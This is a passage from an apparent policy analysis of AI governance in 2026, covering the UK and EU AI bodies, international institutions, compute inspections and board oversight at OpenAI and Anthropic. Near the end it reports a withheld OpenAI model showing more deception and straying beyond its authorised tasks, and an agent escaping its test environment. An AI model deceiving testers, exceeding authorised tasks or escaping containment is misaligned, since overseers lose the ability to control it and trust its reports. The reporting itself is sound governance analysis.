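The institute's supporters might fear that a power to compel would turn it into an ordinary regulator. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from powerful technologies, told Transformer that many of the UK institute's staff can concentrate on advanced models because they are outside a regulatory system. British history partly supports the worry. When Parliament replaced the voluntary body for embryo research with the HFEA, the new authority needed Treasury consent for staff pay and had to offer applicants an appeal.

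However, the link between pay and legal powers is weaker than this suggests. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can fine banks and withdraw their licences, yet it sets its own salaries outside the civil service and is funded by the firms it regulates. Ministers granted the AI institute its exceptions on pay and nationality, and they could keep them if it gained legal powers or withdraw them while it has none.

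The institute's researchers can now test a model, tell the company about a flaw and help to fix it without anyone having to decide whether the flaw broke a rule. If the same finding could lead to a fine or a ban, the institute would lose this informality, and the company would involve its lawyers. The institute would need to write down its criteria, treat competitors equally and keep records that stand up in court. Hiring from the companies would require stricter rules on conflicts of interest. These are features of bureaucracy as Weber described it, and a developer facing a ban would have good reason to want them.

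To keep the informality, Parliament could give another regulator the power to demand access and block a release, and leave the institute as its technical adviser. The separation would not be perfect, because developers would soon realise that the regulator was receiving the institute's findings, but they might still prefer to be tested by experts.

### Why Brussels is slow

The AI Office's hiring problems began before it had any enforcement powers, so the duty to enforce a law cannot have caused them. In 2024 and 2025 its staff wrote guidelines and organised the Code of Practice, under the same pay scales and citizenship rule as now. The Commission's staff rules explain the recruitment delays much better. A separate EU agency would not have helped much, because EU agencies apply largely the same rules. The rules do allow exceptions on citizenship, so the Commission could have been more flexible.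 Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, also attributes the problem to a shortage of European AI experts, many of whom prefer to work elsewhere.

Other delays come from the office's mandate. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, from drafting guidance to representing the Commission abroad, and only half its staff work in the two enforcement teams. The Act itself set a two-year wait before the power to fine took effect, and the office used its first tool within three weeks of that date.

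The EU AI Office will probably be much slower to fine developers than to use its other powers. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, and fined the company two years later. Some of this time is unavoidable, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence and reply, and the courts will annul a decision that skips these steps. But by the end of such a case, an AI developer would have replaced the model several times.

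The office also prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," according to its published guidance, which WSGR cites. It reserves its formal powers for concerns that these dialogues do not resolve, and a larger staff would not change this preference.

### An enforcer with an industrial policy

The Commission also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry. The AI Office helps coordinate "AI Factories", which give European start-ups access to supercomputers, and manages an alliance to spread the use of AI. Henna Virkkunen, who announced the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, is the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, a role that includes reducing Europe's dependence on American companies. The Commission also proposed the package that postponed the high-risk rules.

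These aims could lead the office to be lenient with all developers so that European businesses can use the best models, or to be stricter with American companies than with Mistral, the leading French developer. The conflict resembles the one in the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and license reactors, though European industry can benefit from a model without the AI Office's approval.

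The office also faces pressure over trade. Shortly before its powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, and President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups then wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

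The Commission has responded with statements of intent. An official told Soares that the office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers while watching the market and listening to national regulators and citizens. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. The fine on Google is better evidence than either statement because it shows that the Commission, even under threat, will act against a large American company. But other officials handled that case, under a law with a longer record of enforcement.

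The AI Office is part of the European Commission. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which offers the office some protection against pressure from France or the United States, for example, but not against the influence of the Commission's own industrial plans. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but has no similar rule separating the office from the rest of the Commission. A developer that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Someone who thinks the Commission has been too lenient can use the office's complaint tool, but would find it very hard to get a court to order an investigation.

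## International bodies for AI

The European Commission can fine an American developer, and Britain's institute can ask to test its models. But the June letter to Anthropic showed that the US government can decide who outside the United States uses those models. Governments that want a say in that decision have a reason to look for an international body. By December 2026 they had several: a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the United Nations (UN), a network of national testing institutes, and a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. None of them can inspect a developer or stop a release.

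### How international organisations begin

Founding a new organisation is usually a government's last resort. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), describe four options that governments consider in order. They first use the body that already handles such problems, as they would take a new virus to the World Health Organization. If several bodies could do the job, they select one. If none fits, they change an existing body, for example by revising its treaty. They create a new one only if that fails too. They stop at the first option that is good enough, because nobody can predict how every possible design would turn out. Governments therefore create new bodies rarely and slowly, and are most likely to do so after a crisis, as in the years after 1945.

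One of the book's examples is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants were asking for such courts by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts opened only in 1876, after very long negotiations. By the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year.

This evidence comes from trade, where governments generally expect to gain by cooperating. The four options also overlap, as Jupille and colleagues admit, because founding a body can look like changing an older arrangement. This overlap makes the theory rather hard to refute.

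In *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson examined how often the staff of existing organisations had helped to design new ones. In a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations, they had done so in 65 per cent of cases. Before 1945 governments designed new organisations alone. International officials took part in about 40 per cent of cases from 1945 to 1949, and the share was between about 55 and 80 per cent in each later period.

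The part that officials play in creating international organisations varies widely. Officials from six UN organisations launched the UN's HIV/AIDS programme, and governments did little more than approve it. For the International Energy Agency, governments invited officials to join the negotiations that created it. Governments also had some role in creating every organisation in the sample. The figures therefore show that officials are usually involved, but they don't measure how often officials get their way.

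When officials of existing international organisations help create a new one, their involvement can matter for decades. Johnson's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body most similar to the UN's AI panel. Officials at the UN Environment Programme began trying to create a climate body in 1985, against the wishes of the United States and many other countries. Two years later the Reagan administration drafted the plan for one. But the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization provide part of the IPCC's money, so the United States cannot easily discipline it by withholding its contribution. In 2002 President George W. Bush's officials campaigned to replace the IPCC's American chair with an Indian economist. They won the vote, and the new chair immediately criticised American environmental policy. In *Are states losing control to IOs?*,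 a review of Johnson's book, Busby (2015) describes existing organisations as trying to shape new ones to their own advantage.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's AI bodies began much as Johnson would expect. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of experts. A year later the group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments endorsed both ideas in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the details by consensus in August 2025.

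The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list of candidates for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.

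The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine abstained because one of the members was Russian. Tunisia also abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. The American delegate said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

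Like the IPCC, the AI panel assesses existing research instead of doing its own, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The IPCC is slow because delegates from its member governments approve the summaries of its main reports line by line, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and nobody outside it has to approve the findings. Because governments have not endorsed those findings, any government can dismiss them as the opinion of forty individuals. IPCC summaries are harder to dismiss, since a delegate who approved a sentence about warming cannot easily dispute it later.

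The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members had about three months to write the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. They cite estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. They also find that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

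Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government. However, staff from UN agencies acted as rapporteurs, and Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, supported the work. The drafting staff came from the UN's own university, though they answered to the panel on content. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the magazine *Tech Policy Press* that the report does not establish the panel's independence. This mix of staff and funders gives UN agencies a chance to favour their own subjects, but it also means no single government can severely weaken the panel by refusing to pay.

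From the start, the Assembly also barred the panel from studying military AI, even though governments are especially likely to keep their military systems secret and have the most reason to fear each other's.

### A conference and a commission

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. GDN Online reported that it was not meant to produce a treaty. The first point of convergence listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which few delegates probably disputed before the meeting, is that AI holds significant promise if people weigh its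 opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.

The closest precedent for the new Dialogue is the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners have met every year since 2006 without taking binding decisions. The General Assembly chose locations for only two sessions of the Dialogue, Geneva and then New York in May 2027, and left its future to a review that year.

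*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres may reasonably worry more about being left behind than about the safety of models it cannot build.

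The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, founded the AI for Good Global Commission, which its secretary-general launched on 2 July with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce. The commission's roughly 44 members include other heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues trace the design to the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to spread fast internet access. The new commission also seems to have inherited the problem the old one worked on, because it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

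### The network of national institutes

The bodies with the most technical knowledge are national. In November 2024 ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya but not China, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests. In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated the same openly available model and found that slight differences in method could affect the results, which matters for any treaty that would depend on test scores.

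In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

The network resembles the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors have agreed on common standards since the 1970s. Neither body has legal power, but the Basel Committee's members can impose its standards on banks in their own countries. Most AI institutes (the EU AI Office is the main exception) have no such power over developers, so the network could agree on a good test that most of its members could not require.

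### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

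No Western country signed. At a closed discussion of experts a week later, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries were taking part, although a third of the founders are African. Their point about commitments looks better founded. The agreement's stated aims are that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and nobody has announced any power to test or restrict models. When China first proposed the organisation, an official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

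China has used this method before. In 2016 it opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, with 57 founding members and a structure close to the World Bank's. Britain, Germany and France joined as founders despite American objections, because membership offered contracts and influence over loans. The AI organisation has not yet offered Western governments anything comparable.

Jupille and colleagues would not have expected a new organisation here, since no crisis had discredited the UN bodies that China already belonged to. They assume that governments want to solve a shared problem. Beijing probably also wanted a body it could lead, and even a satisfactory UN agency did not serve that purpose.

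| | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue | Network of institutes | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly resolution | Agreement among governments, with no treaty | Agreement signed by 29 countries |
| Staff | Independent experts, with UN support | UN officials and two ambassadors | Employees of the national institutes | A headquarters in Shanghai |
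| Who pays | The UN and donors | The UN and donors | Each government pays for its own institute | Presumably its members |
| Decision rule | Assess the evidence and recommend nothing | Look for common ground | Agree on how to test | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Who can overrule it | Governments can ignore it or end its mandate | Governments can ignore it or end its mandate | Any member can ignore it | Its member governments |
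| Form | Copied | Copied | Layered | Copied |

### Altman's forum

Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the proposal, published in the *Financial Times* in summer 2026, as an IAEA for AI.

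The comparison is a little misleading, because the IAEA does not control access to anyone's market. Aviation is a closer match, because the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards. If a country falls short, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is also similar. It has about 40 members, but some 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, largely because banks are wary of customers in places it lists as falling short.

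This kind of leverage works only while those excluded have no other supplier. The June letter to Anthropic made the threat of exclusion believable. But Tanner and colleagues report that America's partners were seeking reassurance about access after that episode, and that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Each use of the threat gives other countries another reason to find a second supplier. Chinese models that anyone can download make this easier, although a country that needed the best model would still be in a weak position.

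### The Paris Call and a one-year deadline

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as TNW reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

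France had used the same format and a similar name in 2018 for the Paris Call on cybersecurity, which both governments and companies signed. The United States joined that call three years later, so a country that is absent at the launch may still join. Including companies helps when a government refuses to take part, because American developers can make promises that the US government will not. But a company cannot promise to disobey its own government, which might forbid it to share an alert or admit a foreign tester.

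Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

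The summit's declaration urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of the processors that run AI models. Governments had expressed the same preference before the Geneva meeting.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His examples support national regulators at least as well as they support a global one, because national or regional authorities certify aircraft, approve medicines and license reactors. The international organisations in these fields mostly write standards, give advice or check on governments.

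### The menu

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues described four bodies that governments might want. The first would build scientific consensus. The second would set standards and monitor whether countries follow them. The third, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop AI and spread access to it, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. They identified difficulties with each. For example, spreading access could also spread dangerous abilities, and a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the developers whose models most need safety work.

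*International AI Institutions* (2023), by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviews a larger set of proposals and sorts them by seven functions. For each function, the table lists a familiar example and what exists for AI.

| Function | Older example | For AI, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | UN scientific panel |
| Build political consensus and norms | Yearly climate conferences | Global Dialogue, Paris Call |
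| Coordinate regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Network of institutes, for test methods only |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | IAEA | Only proposals, such as Altman's forum |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Promises to share alerts, in the Paris Call |
| Do joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Nothing on a similar scale |
| Share benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Early efforts by the Shanghai organisation and the ITU's commission |

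Governments have been most willing to found AI bodies that require them to give up very little, such as a panel that cannot make recommendations and a conference that cannot make decisions. Members contribute some travel and staff time. Bodies that could enforce rules, which would take away some of their members' freedom of action, have only been proposed.

### What would an AI inspectorate count?

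Nuclear inspectors weigh declared material to check whether any is missing. The nearest equivalent to bomb material in AI is a model's weights, which are a computer file. Someone could copy the file and leave the original in place, so an audit would find nothing missing.

Chips are easier to count, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the most advanced ones. But the same chips can train a frontier model or simulate the weather, so inspectors could use a count to estimate the most a country could have trained, but not what it actually trained. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has a physical basis, whereas developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, so the meaning of a chip count would change every year.

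Large training runs are fairly easy to find. A run of 10²⁶ operations on some 32,000 H100 chips would draw about 45 megawatts, including servers and cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. An electricity company would notice, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. Iraq's enrichment programme in the 1980s was harder to spot. But a developer can divide the work among several sites or rent chips abroad. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and inspectors looking for copies of a downloadable model would have to search private computers.

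The hardest problem is that governments may refuse inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open all their facilities to inspectors. If an AI treaty exempted the United States and China in the same way, inspectors could inspect only about 10 per cent of the supercomputing power in the UN panel's figures. Without an exemption, both governments would have to admit foreign officials to some of their countries' most valuable companies. In 1946, the American consultants doubted that Americans would tolerate foreign inspectors in nuclear plants, and the US delegate has already refused to cede far smaller powers to the UN.

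The superpowers accepted the nuclear treaty because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An equivalent interest in AI might be keeping criminals from getting models that can break into banks, but the two governments want different things. TNW reports that at the Geneva dialogue, Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce global inequality. A non-proliferation treaty would restrict those models first. A narrower deal may be possible. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants suggested cooperating on incidents involving downloadable models, or on reporting risks to the financial system.

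A less ambitious body could inspect governments instead of companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. It audits how well each country supervises its own airlines and manufacturers, so its auditors do not have to examine every aircraft. With a similar body for AI, governments would not have to admit foreign inspectors to their leading laboratories. But this approach would require competent national regulators, and the United States does not yet have a statute that creates one.

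### One organisation or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether a single international organisation should govern AI. A central body has more political weight and saves members from paying for the same work several times, which matters most to countries with few diplomats. It can also stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them. But central bodies tend to be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules discourage governments from joining. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

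Keeping up with AI diplomacy is a burden for small countries. Between mid-June and late July 2026, a foreign ministry that wanted to follow it had to track meetings in France, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. UN officials reduced the burden by holding three of the Geneva meetings in the same week. One participant in the experts' discussion thought the UN should act like the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating other bodies instead of designing new frameworks. This would take few resources and leave other options open, but the UN has no way to make the United States or China cooperate.

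### A small club or everyone?

The first argument for a small club is that few countries matter technically. An agreement between the United States and China would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in the panel's figures. Adding 190 other governments would bring many more objections but little more computing power to control. Members of a small club can also share secrets, such as a method for attacking a power grid, that nobody would put before the General Assembly.

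In practice the clubs have formed around one of the two powers or left both out. The United States leads Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, not including China. Several experts questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. The G7 has its own voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, but its leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in June 2026. Agreement among similar countries is evidently not enough to produce strict rules.

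Guterres made the opposite case in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape everyone's future, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His argument is about legitimacy, but there is also a practical reason to include every country. A developer can move to a country that was left out, and criminals there can run a downloaded model. A government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to stop either.

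Universal membership suits scientific assessments better than limits on training. An assessment becomes more useful as more governments trust it, and one country's use of it doesn't reduce its value to others. Limits on training would do little unless both leading powers accepted them, and a large assembly could discuss them for years without getting either to agree. A few powers settled the main terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the world then joined, partly in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Access to models and processors could similarly encourage countries to join an AI agreement, and most governments asked for such access before the Geneva meeting. The two powers would first have to agree on terms, and in July they were still preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump.

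Smaller countries are meanwhile keeping their options open. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later.

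## Oversight built by the AI companies themselves

Few governments can stop the release of an AI model, so the company that built it usually decides whether to release it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Directors who give up profits to protect people outside the company are likely to face opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic changed this arrangement so that investors do not choose most of the directors. A nonprofit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's.

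### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their legal duty was to the mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. Investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

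The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive had the authority to do so. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

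The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to fears about a product, so the case doesn't show whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. The directors learned that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power when the staff can take their knowledge to a rival.

### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise American charities, mainly to stop insiders from taking charitable assets for themselves. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, and it completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit,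 renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.

The attorneys general attached conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
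- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but does not sit on that board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is unusually strict, since it removes the balancing test where profit and safety are most likely to conflict. The separation between the two boards is much weaker. When the restructuring closed, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman, so they would have had to dismiss themselves to dismiss that board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial interest, because its grants depend largely on the value of its OpenAI shares.

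### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation, and the company added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they were to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced a new trustee.

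The trust's directors became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. This gave the deciding vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

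The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they do not approve models. If they objected, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. This process might work for a slow change of strategy but seems poorly suited to a release planned for next week.

### The founders' share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single new share, Class F, to be held by a company the seven co-founders own. The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give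 away 98 per cent of their stock and still help to decide that vote.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' voting share ends after fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date.

It is harder to establish how easily others can change the trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished three weeks before the share filing. The company's charter requires the trustees' consent to convert the trustees'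 stock. Finding no way around the trustees in the charter, loops inferred that any such route must be in the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees are to receive their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the same kind of coalition of leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. That may be realistic, because trustees could hardly run the company without the support of either group. But the trust would then constrain investors more than the people who build the models.

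The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' votes were meant to protect them from shareholder pressure. The founders could then outvote a fund that wanted riskier releases, but also one that wanted more caution. People harmed by a model have no vote. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its purposes.

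Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's trust to run the company once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to notice a badly run company, but would probably need outside help to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers.

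### Who can overrule whom

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Company charters, and terms agreed with two attorneys general | A company charter and a trust agreement |
| Staff | Foundation directors, most of whom also sat on the company's board in 2025 | Trustees who choose their successors, and the directors they elect |
| Who pays | The company, which also accounts for most of the foundation's wealth | The company |
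| Decision rule | The mission alone on safety, and a balance of interests elsewhere | Balance stockholders' returns, the people affected and the public purpose |
| Who can overrule it | The foundation can replace the directors; the attorneys general can enforce their terms | The trust can replace a majority of directors; founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust |
| Form | Layered | Layered |

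In both companies, the body that can refuse a release is still a board or one of its committees, with a further layer above it. That layer has precedents too. A family trust elects most of the directors of the New York Times Company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the capital of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, but 77 per cent of the votes. In 2025 it forced out the chairman and six other directors after a dispute over the company's direction, which shows that a foundation can control a large listed company. But the foundation was trying to improve the business, whereas an AI foundation might have to intervene at the expense of its company's business.

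OpenAI has the stronger arrangement on paper, because neither its managers nor its employees can vote to end oversight by the attorneys general. The attorneys general obtained that role by conversion, using laws about charitable property to set terms for AI safety, much as the Commerce Department used export law. They had the most leverage while OpenAI needed their approval to restructure. They can still sue if OpenAI breaks a condition, but they have no laboratory for checking whether the safety committee is doing its job.

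McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a claim of control can be checked only if it comes with a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. Kolter's committee has a named chair and clear power to stop a release, but it is not publicly known to have used that power against the managers' wishes. Anthropic's trustees are also named, but they have power over directors rather than models. Both companies promised auditors and board reviews to the White House. These would provide more information but would not give anyone the power to overrule the board.

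### Two tests of self-restraint

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models until its safeguards were adequate, even if this meant pausing alone. Its board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also reasoned that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

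In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed it within a week. Mowshowitz is also critical in his reading of the share filing, finding that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down on its own, and that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI development.

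Kaplan could be right about the consequences, since pausing alone might let a less careful competitor take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause alone matters only when competitors carry on. The company withdrew the promise when keeping it was becoming expensive.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people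 AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

This is better evidence of restraint than a charter, because OpenAI gave up sales and time. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor in November. Regulators were also already asking about escaped models. No public evidence indicates that the foundation had to force the decision. The episode suggests that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop, but it doesn't show that anyone could make them stop.

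### Limits shared between rivals

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits that all the leading laboratories would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

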